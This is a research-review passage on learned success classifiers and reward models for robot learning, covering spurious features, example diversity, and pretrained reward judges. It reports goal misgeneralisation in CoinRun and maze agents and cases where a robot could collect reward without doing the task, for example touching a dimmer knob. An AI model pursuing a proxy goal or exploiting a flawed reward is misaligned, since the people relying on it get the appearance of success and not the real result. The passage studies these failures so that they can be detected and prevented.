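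This gives the robot a reason to explore even where an ordinary classifier's reward would be almost zero. Mixup and similar smoothing methods also avoid near-zero rewards, but Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) explains that they can cause the error described earlier, in which the robot gets stuck behind a maze wall. By contrast, MURAL's reward for a dead end falls each time the robot visits it. When the classifier generalises between states, unfamiliar states that resemble the success examples also tend to score higher than other unfamiliar states, so the robot doesn't have to explore everywhere.

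Exact scoring is too slow because it means training two classifiers for every state, which took 15 to 21 seconds per state in these experiments. Li and colleagues cut this to about 0.009 seconds with the same kind of inner and outer training as few-shot goal inference. However, their training "tasks" consist of the current data plus one of its own states, labelled once as a success and once as a failure. The resulting classifier can adapt quickly to either label, but it has learned nothing from other jobs about which features usually matter.

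The researchers tested MURAL with 150 success examples per task in simulated mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a walking task and a task for a robot hand. It generally learned faster than even the versions of VICE that had an added reward for novelty. In one maze, it had visited only about 70% of the possible states by the end of training, so it wasn't simply exploring every state.

In another maze, the examples showed goals only on the left, but there were closer ones on the right. VICE went left and got stuck, while MURAL explored both sides and settled on the right. In this test, though, the environment gave a reward at the hidden goals. A robot with only the user's photographs would have no such confirmation that it had found another kind of success.

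These results concern exploration. The classifiers received short lists of numbers, such as positions and joint angles, and the examples came from the same simulation in which the robot practised. In the hand task, the designers had already excluded the hand's pose by giving the classifier only the object's position. *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (2023) also uses this type of classifier to guide exploration, by choosing practice goals.

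### When every photograph has the same tablecloth

Suppose all 80 photographs show a mug on a coaster on a striped tablecloth, while the robot practises on a bare table. The cloth alone perfectly distinguishes the photographs from the robot's states, and the user hasn't indicated whether it matters.

Few-shot goal inference wouldn't detect the coincidence, but it might not need to. If the earlier tasks included many tablecloths, spread evenly over successes and failures, the classifier would have learned to ignore them. It would then ignore the stripes even if the user wanted them for a party. If the earlier tasks all used one bare table, as the rope tasks used one fixed background, nothing in training would have taught the classifier to ignore a cloth.

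MURAL's reward can briefly reflect the ambiguity. For example, the robot may not yet have produced a scene with the mug on a coaster on the bare table. If the algorithm labels this scene a success, the classifier can fit all the data perfectly by using the mug's position. It can fit the data equally well with a failure label by using the cloth, so the reward is 0.5. A scene with the mug beside the coaster on the bare table has a reward close to zero once the robot has visited it many times. This difference encourages the robot to try putting the mug on the coaster.

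But MURAL can't check whether the attempt worked. It adds the new state to the negatives, and after M visits the reward has fallen to 1/(M + 2). The data then wrongly suggest that success requires the striped cloth. The initial score of 0.5 also doesn't show that the cloth caused the uncertainty, because any sufficiently unfamiliar state can get the same score.

Of the three methods, only VICE-RAQ can learn that the cloth doesn't matter, because it can show the user a mug on a coaster on the bare table. Before the user answers, an ideal discriminator gives every bare-table state the lowest possible score, wherever the mug is. A "yes" makes this scene one of the 81 positives. If the mug is on the coaster in 2% of the robot's states, the scene's log-odds then rise to about −0.5, while a bare table with the mug beside the coaster keeps the lowest score. The robot can now earn more reward by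 placing the mug correctly. A large network might still memorise the one exception, so several such answers would be safer.

The robot may never ask about a successful state. If the classifier relies entirely on the cloth, all the bare-table states get the same score, so the robot chooses among them effectively at random. If 2% of the states are successes, 25 questions have only a 40% chance of including one, and 75 questions have a 78% chance. No question can help if the robot never gets the mug onto the coaster.

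In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) offer a more direct way to choose which label to request. They train several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but make predictions that are as independent of each other as possible on new, unlabelled data. In the mug task, one classifier might use the cloth and another the mug's position. These classifiers would disagree about a mug on a coaster on the bare table, so the algorithm would request that label and keep whichever classifier was right. A single classifier that relied on the cloth could be confidently wrong about the same scene, so requesting labels where it was least certain might miss the problem.

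In tests where a misleading feature matched the label in every training example, this method did better with four new labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. Lee and colleagues tested it on image and text classification, where the new data don't depend on the classifier, but a robot would have to produce at least one state that distinguishes the two explanations.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the robot's teaching data to work out which features the person didn't convey well, and directs questions at those features. The robot asks the person which of two options is better and explains which features to consider. In simulation, targeting the questions improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, targeting and explanations each helped, and they worked better together. For the mug, such a question could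 compare a coaster on a striped cloth with one on a bare table, so that the user would explicitly consider the cloth.

If the robot also practises on the striped cloth, the cloth does little to help a classifier tell the examples of success from the practice images, as with the cork coaster. But VICE-RAQ then has no bare-table images for the user to label, so the practice won't show whether the reward still works without the cloth. The user could check by removing the cloth for part of the practice and continuing to label images.

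## Does the diversity of examples matter more than their number?

Removing the tablecloth takes a few seconds, and by the survival formula, the next few photographs without it would be more useful than another 50 with it in place. But that formula describes an idealised learner, and few experiments on real success classifiers have varied number and diversity separately. More experiments have done so with policies, but these learn actions instead of judgements of success, so the results apply only partly to classifiers.

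### Learned rewards in unfamiliar scenes

In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) trained a network to judge whether two videos show the same task. The robot predicts what its possible actions would look like and uses the network to choose those that best match a person's video of the task. The training data included 120 robot videos for each of three tasks, all from one simulated scene in two arrangements. The researchers added thousands of videos of people handling objects in many different places, then tested the network's judgements as a reward in scenes with new colours, camera angles and layouts.

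Adding the human videos raised success by 15 to 20 percentage points, but it increased both the diversity and the number of examples, so this result doesn't show which mattered more. When the researchers kept the human videos and cut the robot videos from 120 per task to 20, performance fell only slightly, so more recordings of the same scene helped little once the network had varied ones.

In a new scene, a real robot succeeded in 5 of 20 trials when the reward was trained only on robot videos, no better than with random actions. Adding human videos of six tasks raised this to 13, and adding human videos of twelve tasks raised it to 10. With so few trials, the difference between 13 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

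The negatives in this method are pairs of videos that show different tasks, and they come from the same varied collection as the positives, so a particular kitchen can appear in both groups. If the positives are photographs from 50 homes and the negatives come from a robot practising in only one, the other homes appear only among the positives, and the benefit that Chen and colleagues measured may not appear.

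Some studies of success classifiers varied only the number of examples. In *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations* (2021), going from five demonstrations to ten improved the classifier so little that the researchers kept to five. Eysenbach and colleagues found that far fewer than 200 examples were enough for some tasks. Neither result shows what effect more varied examples would have had.

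Newer reward models train on much larger collections, but their average scores can hide failures in particular scenes. *RoboReward* tested how accurately 22 models judged a robot's progress on a five-point scale. Its own model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points, but its error was 1.394 points on recordings of one two-armed robot. *Robometer* (2026) notes that earlier reward models were mostly tested on familiar robot arms, camera angles or scenes. It compares models on 976 new recordings, collected at three institutions so that none of the models could have trained on them.

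*RoboScape-R* (2025) plots several rewards over one successful attempt in a new scene. A reward module that had never trained on that scene gave meaningless values, while one based on a model trained on massive data still worked. A single successful attempt can't show whether the better reward would also have rejected failures.

### The same number of demonstrations in more places

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports the most detailed measurements. The researchers recorded people doing tasks with hand-held grippers and trained robot policies to imitate them. One task was to pick up a bottle, tilt it over a mug and put it on a red coaster. Another was to put a computer mouse on a mouse pad. They collected up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different bottle or mouse in each, and tested the policies in eight new environments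 with new objects.

They also trained on fractions of the data, so their results can be compared at nearly equal total amounts of data. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Environments, each with its own object | Bottle, about 225 demonstrations | Bottle, about 450 | Mouse, about 225 | Mouse, about 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | – | 0.15 | – |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
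| 8 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

With four environments, doubling the number of demonstrations changed almost nothing. Spreading the same 225 demonstrations over eight environments instead of four raised the mouse score from 0.38 to 0.62. But with 225 demonstrations, 32 environments gave lower scores than 16 in both tasks, probably because seven demonstrations per environment were too few to learn the movements well. The researchers recommend about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments for tasks of this difficulty. Policies trained that way on two other tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, succeeded about 90% of the time in new places.

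The researchers also fitted a *power law*, in which the shortfall from a perfect score falls as a fixed power of the number N of environment-object pairs. For the mouse task, the fit is about

$$1-\text{score} \approx 1.26\,N^{-0.68},$$

so each doubling of N removes about 38% of the remaining shortfall. A score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. The fit rests on only six points, the largest at 32, so that prediction is a long extrapolation.

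In the survival formula, the number of false requirements falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. A power law can still result if features differ in how often they change. Suppose q, the share of scenes in which a feature takes its usual value, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across the irrelevant features. The average probability that a false requirement survives n scenes is then 2/(n + 1), which roughly halves each time n doubles. The first few kitchens rule out the features that change often, and the rest are needed for those that rarely change. This may not be what happened in the experiment, since the policies also made movement errors unrelated to false requirements.

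Larger studies support the same conclusion. *π0.5* (2025) trained a household robot on data from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes. *RoboCasa365* (2026) compared 5, 25 and 2,500 simulated kitchens and found that training on more kitchens notably improved performance, even after further training on the kitchens used for testing.

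*EgoVerse* (2026) varied the number of scenes from 1 to 16 in recordings of people folding clothes. Once there was a moderate amount of data, more recordings in the same scenes helped less and less, while new scenes still helped. The study measured how closely the model's predicted movements matched a person's, without running a robot. That measure can be misleading, because a policy that predicts movements better may perform worse on a robot. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, one policy had a lower prediction error than another (0.0049 against 0.006) but a lower score on the real robot (0.72 against 0.90).

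Examples can be varied without collecting them in new locations. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) varied both the number of simulated environments and the number of altered views of each state. Going from 100 environments to 10,000 raised success under new camera angles from 0.27 to 0.43. With 10,000 environments, going from 5 altered views per state to 20 raised it from 0.38 to 0.48. Per doubling of the data, extra views raised success more than extra environments did, although the two comparisons start from different points. But altering images doesn't always help when data are scarce. *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026) reports that randomising the background had mixed effects with 100 demonstrations per task but helped on all three test tasks with 1,000.

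Policies need many demonstrations partly because they have to learn movements. A success classifier only has to output one number for each image, so it might need fewer images per kitchen. On the other hand, a classifier, unlike an imitation policy, also needs negatives and has to withstand a robot that is searching for its mistakes. The experiments on policies are therefore good evidence that near-identical examples lose their value quickly, but they don't show how many photographs a classifier needs.

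### When each room has its own light and table

Suppose a user takes photographs in two rooms. The first has an oak table and bright light, and the second has a steel table and dim light. The table and the light both vary, but only together, so a learner that considers pairs of features can't rule out a false link between them, no matter how many photographs the user adds in either room.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied a similar problem in large robot datasets, which often combine separate collections from different laboratories. They measured how much an irrelevant feature v, such as the camera angle, reveals about a relevant one u, such as which object the robot should pick up. Their measure is *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large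 collections that share no values of u or v, with the features independent inside each collection, it equals

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where C adds up the variety of both features inside both collections, measured in bits. If each collection has one object and one camera angle, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

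That drop somewhat overstates the improvement. The camera angle still reveals which collection a picture came from, which is one bit of information, but that bit is now a smaller part of the total. Removing that bit completely requires the collections to overlap. Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the measure that falls as the overlap grows and reaches zero when both collections contain the same values.

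Their experiments show both effects. In simulation, they trained three kinds of policy on two collections, each with its own range of camera angles and its own object positions, then tested them with the pairings swapped. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together raised the policies' success rates from zero. But when they increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own angle, so that the angle identified the task exactly, one policy's success rate in the swapped pairings fell to zero.

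Xing and colleagues then trained a real robot on two tasks with different objects, each filmed from a different camera position. With the camera positions swapped, the robot succeeded in only 20% of trials and often did the task it had seen from that position in training. Adding "bridge" demonstrations, which showed a third object from both positions, raised success to 75% and eliminated this error. These demonstrations also increased the amount of data, but generating artificial views of the existing demonstrations from the other camera position still raised success to 55%.

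Covering every combination would avoid the problem, but with five features of ten values each, that would take 100,000 scenes. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested alternatives in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. In the "diagonal" plan, every feature changes to a new value at once, so the features vary only together. In the "stair" plan, the person changes one feature at a time, so each new table appears under at least two kinds of light. Both plans need far fewer changes than full coverage, and in simulation both generally did better than choosing combinations at random.

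On a real robot, a policy trained with one of these efficient plans succeeded in 59 of 90 unfamiliar combinations, compared with 22 for a policy trained on the same amount of data without deliberate variation. In entirely new environments, the success rates were 77.5% with variation and 2.5% without. The small set of varied examples worked well partly because the policy had already learned from a much larger robot dataset. Without that earlier training, it succeeded in 28 of the 90 combinations.

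### Why the easier feature tends to win

If two features fit the examples equally well, which one the network follows depends on how it learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, so colour and shape were equally reliable guides to the goal. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it followed colour and went for the gem 89% of the time.

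Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, found a similar preference in six pretrained robot policies. They trained each policy further on data in which every colour always went with one kind of object, such as blue with stars and red with cups. They then asked for a blue cup when only a blue star and a red cup were present. Of the attempts that followed either colour or kind of object, 59% to 79% followed colour, depending on the policy. Size was usually among the weakest features. Some of the preference may come from the large datasets used in pretraining, not from colour being easier to compute.

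A calculation shows how ease alone could produce such a preference. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted pixel values from an 84-by-84 image, and every training success is bright and every failure dim. Relative to the average, brightness shifts all 7,056 pixels by 0.1, up for successes and down for failures. The mug's position shifts 50 pixels by 0.5 in the same way. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent changes each one in proportion to its pixel's shift, so each pixel's contribution to the score is proportional to its shift squared. Brightness contributes 7,056 × 0.1², or about 71, and the mug's position contributes 50 × 0.5², or 12.5. The classifier would therefore reject a mug on its coaster in dim light, even though the mug's position perfectly predicted success in training.

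Real photographs make it even harder to learn whether the mug is on the coaster. If the coaster can be anywhere on the table, no fixed set of pixels shows whether the mug is on it, so the network has to learn to compare two positions, which it doesn't need to do for brightness. Xing and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains why policies trained on fragmented data follow the camera view instead of the instruction, because views differ more between collections than instructions do.

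### A coin that moved in 2% of levels

The clearest test of rare variation used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

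The agent's value function went wrong as well as its actions. It gave high values near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and a value function is closer to a success classifier than a policy is. A replication in *CoinRun* (2023) also shows how easy it is to overlook such a failure. The agent collected the coin in 59% of the test levels, only about 3.6 percentage points more than an agent choosing at random among three rightward movements. Without that comparison, 59% could seem reasonable.

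When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the problem became much less common. The number of levels matters as well as the percentage, which may be why this result seems to contradict the idealised prediction that rare variation is nearly as bad as none. The replication used 100,000 levels, and 2% of those would be 2,000 exceptions. In 50 photographs, 2% is one exception, and if each photograph has a 2% chance of being unusual, there is a 36% chance that none are.

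Yet even a large number of exceptions may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in mazes where cheese was usually in one corner. Standard training produced agents that headed for the corner rather than the cheese, unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a variant where the cheese usually sat on a dish, exceptions in about 1% of levels were enough. The program kept generating new levels, so even 1% meant many exceptions, while a learner that deletes requirements would have needed only one.

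The difference is that these agents learn from average reward. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward, and imperfect training may never correct a loss that small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an agent can count as nearly optimal whenever the share of exceptions is no larger than the error that training tolerates. Training methods that select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the possible reward did better, and all the ones tested on the corner maze worked when 1% of levels were exceptions.

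How widely a feature varies matters, as well as how often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of a CoinRun level could find coins anywhere in the level. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, by contrast, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

### Fifty photographs

Suppose the user can take 50 photographs and wants the robot to ignore the light, the tablecloth, the mug's colour, the coaster's material and the direction of the handle. Ten photographs in each of five kitchens would give only five independent values for anything that stays the same within a kitchen. It would be better to change something before every photograph, preferably in the room where the robot will practise.

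The stair plan changes one feature at a time, so 49 changes give 50 different scenes. If all five features changed at once, the same 49 changes would give only about ten scenes, with five near-identical photographs of each. The stair plan also separates pairs of features that would otherwise vary only together. Each setting should appear in more than one photograph, because a network can treat a single exception as a small error or memorise it.

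Not all 50 photographs need to show success. If the irrelevant features vary evenly, 25 successes are plenty to rule out false requirements about single features. The other 25 photographs could be matched negatives, which show the same scenes with the mug beside the coaster.

Even 50 well-chosen examples may be too few to train a neural network from scratch, since 80 successes weren't enough for VICE in the real mug task until the robot could ask questions. *AutoEval* (2025), a system that tests robot policies automatically, used about 1,000 labelled images per scene to adapt a pretrained model into a success classifier. When accuracy was still below 95%, the researchers ran the classifier, collected the images it got wrong and retrained it on them. A user who can take only a few more photographs could do the same, by trying the classifier on new arrangements of the mug and coaster and photographing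 the ones it misclassifies.

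## Do pretrained models already know which features to ignore?

The model that AutoEval adapted into a success classifier had already trained on a much larger, general collection of data. This *pretraining* does a similar job to the earlier tasks in few-shot goal inference, although the data need not involve robots or success. It has become the normal starting point. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robot behaviour. If such a model already responds weakly to lighting and tablecloths, the user's photographs don't have to rule them out as signs of success.

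### Small classifiers on frozen features

A common recipe for teaching a robot a single task comes from HIL-SERL, a system described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The robot practises while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong. For each task, the researchers train a success classifier in advance, which gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The system processes camera images with ResNet-10, a small network pretrained on ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs. Luo and colleagues chose pretrained features to improve robustness and generalisation and to make reinforcement learning more stable.

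*PAKT* follows this recipe with a *frozen* ResNet-10, meaning that training never changes its weights and only the small layers after it learn the task. An operator steers the robot by remote control through short attempts and holds down a button while the task counts as done. Frames recorded with the button down become positives and the rest become negatives, giving about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. The operator deliberately includes near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted, sits unevenly or touches the wrong slot. The classifier then stays fixed while the robot practises. With PAKT's full system, the robot succeeded in 98% to 100% of its final attempts on four assembly tasks.

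By contrast, Singh and colleagues' robot failed every trial of the mug task with a fixed classifier. PAKT's near-miss negatives probably account for part of the difference. PAKT's robot also had demonstrations and human corrections to keep it away from strange states, and it started each attempt holding the part.

It is hard to tell how much the pretrained features contributed. The positive and negative examples came from the same attempts at the same bench, so lighting and background could hardly distinguish them, regardless of which encoder was used.

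Pretraining matters more when the two groups do differ. In the earlier calculation with raw pixels, brightness contributed 71 to the classifier's score and the mug's position contributed 12.5. Suppose pretrained features respond to brightness a tenth as strongly as raw pixels do, but respond equally strongly to the mug's position. Each contribution is proportional to the square of the response, so brightness now contributes about 0.7, much less than the 12.5 from the mug's position.

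PAKT's 0.85 threshold, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.7, hides some of the remaining influence. If dim light adds 3.0 to the log-odds, as in the earlier example, a well-placed mug might score 3 in bright light and 6 in dim light, and earn the reward in both. But the lighting can still change the result in borderline cases. A mug on the coaster's rim that scores −1 in bright light would score 2 in dim light and pass.

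### What the camera leaves out

PAKT also removes irrelevant features before any network processes the image. Both cameras are on the robot's wrist, so they mostly show the part in the gripper and the place where it should go. The operator gave demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand, and kept their hands out of both views.

A wrist camera can also make a relation easier to learn, such as whether the mug is on the coaster. As long as the gripper holds the mug, the mug appears in nearly the same part of every image. Whenever the mug is on the coaster, the coaster also appears in one particular part of the image, wherever it is on the table. A classifier could therefore check a fixed set of pixels, which wouldn't work with a camera on the wall. The drawback is that the gripper never lets go in PAKT's tasks, as in some of RCE's examples.

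HIL-SERL applies a similar idea to the robot's own position. It measures the gripper's position relative to where the attempt began and varies that starting point, so the policy can still work when the target moves.

However, a narrow view can leave out the evidence needed to judge success. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, including some from camera angles that didn't show whether the task was done. None of the models' outputs indicated that the necessary view was missing.

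### Reward models for many tasks

PAKT needs about 4,500 labelled images for each new task. A general reward model instead takes a video and a written instruction, and scores how well the robot followed the instruction.

*TOPReward* (2026) scores videos of robot attempts using a pretrained *vision-language model*, a model trained on images and text, without any training on rewards. It calculates the score from the probabilities of the model's answers. In a test with 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer, which had trained on labelled robot data.

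RoboReward starts from a similar model and trains it further on about 45,000 videos, scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The researchers chose this scale after comparing learned rewards in simulation. Robots that practised with a learned progress score did nearly as well as those with the true reward, and five levels worked as well as a continuous score. A learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse. Since the true reward was itself success-or-failure, the difficulty is in learning such a reward accurately, probably because a misjudged episode gets the full reward or none, while a progress score can be slightly wrong and still useful. PAKT's yes-or-no classifiers worked well, but each had to recognise only one task.

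Most robot videos that researchers have collected show successes, so *RoboReward* adds the artificial failures described earlier. An experiment with its smaller model shows how much these failures matter. The table gives the average error in levels.

| Training of the smaller model | All test videos | Test videos from RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Real failures, no artificial ones | 1.450 | 0.797 |
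| Real failures and changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Real failures, changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Without the artificial failures, reward training made the pretrained model worse overall. All the real failures came from RoboArena, a collection recorded with one type of robot, while every video from the other collections had the top score. The model could therefore have learned to give high scores to anything that didn't look like RoboArena. Using a frozen, pretrained vision network didn't prevent the error. The artificial failures reuse the successful videos, so each scene appears with both high and low scores, which is roughly what the log-odds condition requires.

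They don't cover every mistake, though. Changing the instruction teaches it to check which task the robot did, but if the robot puts the mug on the wrong coaster, the instruction is the same and only one relation in the scene has changed.

### Accuracy in unfamiliar scenes

RoboReward's test instructions don't appear in its training data, but many test videos come from the same collections as the training videos. The researchers also used the larger model's scores to train a real robot in two settings that were new to the model. The table shows success over 20 trials, with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model from Google, for comparison.

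| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

These results show useful transfer to new scenes, though with only two tasks the gap to human judgement is uncertain.

A larger test gave a much worse result. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) collected 124,354 simulated attempts at 85 tasks, more than two-thirds of them failures. Its reward model, trained on part of the collection, reached a *balanced accuracy* of 97.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%. On the same test, Robometer reached 71.1% and the larger RoboReward model only 50.6%.

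The test attempts behind the 97.6% came from the same 50 tasks as the training attempts, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy in unseen scenes. The older models had trained on other data, so their results are better evidence about unfamiliar scenes. The researchers had to convert those models' progress scores into verdicts of success or failure, but a poor cut-off can't explain much of the gap. Ranking attempts needs no cut-off, and Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 75% of the time here, compared with 93% in TOPReward's test. RoboReward's larger model did so only 52% of the time.

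Zhao and colleagues came closer to measuring transfer when they trained on only 10 tasks and tested on all 50. Their model ranked successes above failures 97.5% of the time, though all 50 tasks shared one simulator, so the other 40 probably looked similar to the 10 used for training. Spreading the same 4,739 attempts over all 50 tasks raised ranking accuracy to 99.1%. But it left fewer examples for each of the original 10 tasks, and the error in estimating progress on them rose from 0.120 to 0.139, on a scale from 0 to 1.

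### Demonstrations that correct the model

A pretrained model can recognise a mug in different lighting and still misjudge when a task is finished. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that a vision-language model often gave the reward too early, for example when the robot had only picked up a can it was supposed to put somewhere. In another simulated task, a robot trained on such rewards earned more and more of them but never succeeded.

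Their method, Demo2Reward, uses three to ten demonstrations to rewrite the model's instruction and leaves its weights alone. It cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at different steps, and a person labels whether the task is done at each step. A second model looks at the first one's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which the algorithm keeps if it improves the score

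$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}.$$

In the can task, the original instruction accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips and all the finished ones, for a score of 0.749. The best new instruction accepted none of the unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that never gives a reward would score 1.000, so the search can easily get stuck on one like that, and the researchers repeat the search from several starting points to address this. These error rates come from the same three demonstrations that shaped the instruction, so they could be higher in new scenes.

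The better instructions helped robots learn. After about 100 practice attempts at putting a lid on a pot, a real robot's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with the original instruction, and about as high as with a hand-written success test.

Some of the new instructions list features to ignore, such as "Ignore slight rotation or minor misalignment", while another requires a mug to be fully under the coffee machine. The demonstrations therefore corrected the model both on what to ignore and on what to require. But the search can also pick up incidental details of the scene. One instruction called a blue stick red, apparently because of how the gripper looked in front of it, and this wrong description improved the model's judgements. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction may fit the demonstrations too closely if the visual conditions later change, and suggest including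 several camera angles.

*ProcVLM* (2026) also found that a few examples can correct a pretrained model, this time by training it further. After the model trained on one success and one failure for each real-robot task, the agreement between its verdicts and the truth rose from 0.67 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The demonstrations didn't cover every camera angle, so some test videos may have shown angles missing from the new examples.

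### Several endings from one demonstration

A single demonstration can provide more than one success example. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) trains a success classifier using the final 3% of frames in each demonstration as positives and all earlier frames as negatives. A 200-frame demonstration therefore gives six positives instead of one, which is meant to capture small variations among valid endings.

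Those six frames can show that the mug's exact position or the gripper's pose may vary a little. They add almost no information about the light or the tablecloth, which barely change between frames. The cut-off can also mislabel frames. If the mug was already in place during the last 10%, the cut-off labels most of those successful frames as negatives.

In a simulated task where it had to open a box and put two shoes in it, GORDON's robot completed the whole task 81.5% of the time with the classifier's bonus and never without it. The main part of the reward measures how close the scene is to the average ending, and the researchers explain that this distance alone can't always distinguish a finished task from an almost finished one.

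GORDON gets most of its invariance from how it describes the scene. It reduces each image to a list of objects with their types, positions and sizes, plus the distances between them, and leaves out the robot. When the researchers changed the colours in the shoe task, GORDON's reward did not change. XIRL, which learns from pixels, gave successful attempts higher total rewards than failures with the original colours, but lower ones with the new colours. GORDON's object positions came from the simulator. In a real kitchen, a detector would have to find the mug under each kind of light, so some of the invariance would depend on the detector's training.

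### When the task is to dim a lamp

The same insensitivity becomes a problem if the user asks the robot to dim a lamp. Suppose every success photograph shows the gripper on the dimmer knob, which the robot has rarely touched in the negatives. If the gripper's position affects the features as strongly as the mug's position did, it contributes 12.5 to the score, while brightness contributes only 0.7. The robot can then earn most of the reward by touching the knob without dimming the lamp.

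Negatives that show the gripper on the knob with the lamp still bright would fix this, because only brightness would then distinguish them from the positives. The classifier could learn to use it, though the signal would be weak. But if the frozen encoder discards brightness completely, no set of examples can restore it.

What an encoder keeps depends on its pretraining. Gao and colleagues distinguish models trained to match images with text from models trained on videos of people or for fine visual detail. A network trained only to name objects can do so without recording how bright the room is. Captions sometimes mention a dark room, so a vision-language model is more likely to keep that information. RoboReward, Zhao and colleagues' model, and *RoboJev* (2026), an openly available success judge, all freeze the vision encoder during training, so their reward data can't recover a detail that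 the encoder has lost.

The loss can also happen elsewhere. A camera with automatic exposure brightens a dim picture, which may hide the result of dimming the lamp. PAKT avoids this by fixing its exposure time. GORDON's scene description has no entries for brightness or colour, so it can't express "dim the lamp" or "use the red mug" unless someone adds them.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, the layers on top may fail to use it for a new task. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on frozen image features to compare how well two states satisfy an instruction. The network ranked 93% of pairs correctly on familiar tasks, including opening a drawer, but only 51% on closing one. The paper attributes much of this drop to the true reward for closing, which was nearly all-or-nothing and so matched the network's gradual scores poorly.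 On expert attempts alone, the network's rank correlation with the true reward fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72.

None of these studies reports separate results for a task defined by light, so it is unknown how often frozen features would fail at one. A user can check a particular encoder with two pairs of photographs. One pair should differ only in whether the lamp is bright or dim, and the other only in something irrelevant, such as the position of a spoon. If the encoder's output changes much less for the lamp than for the spoon, taking more photographs will help little. Training the encoder as well, or giving the robot a light sensor, would be better.
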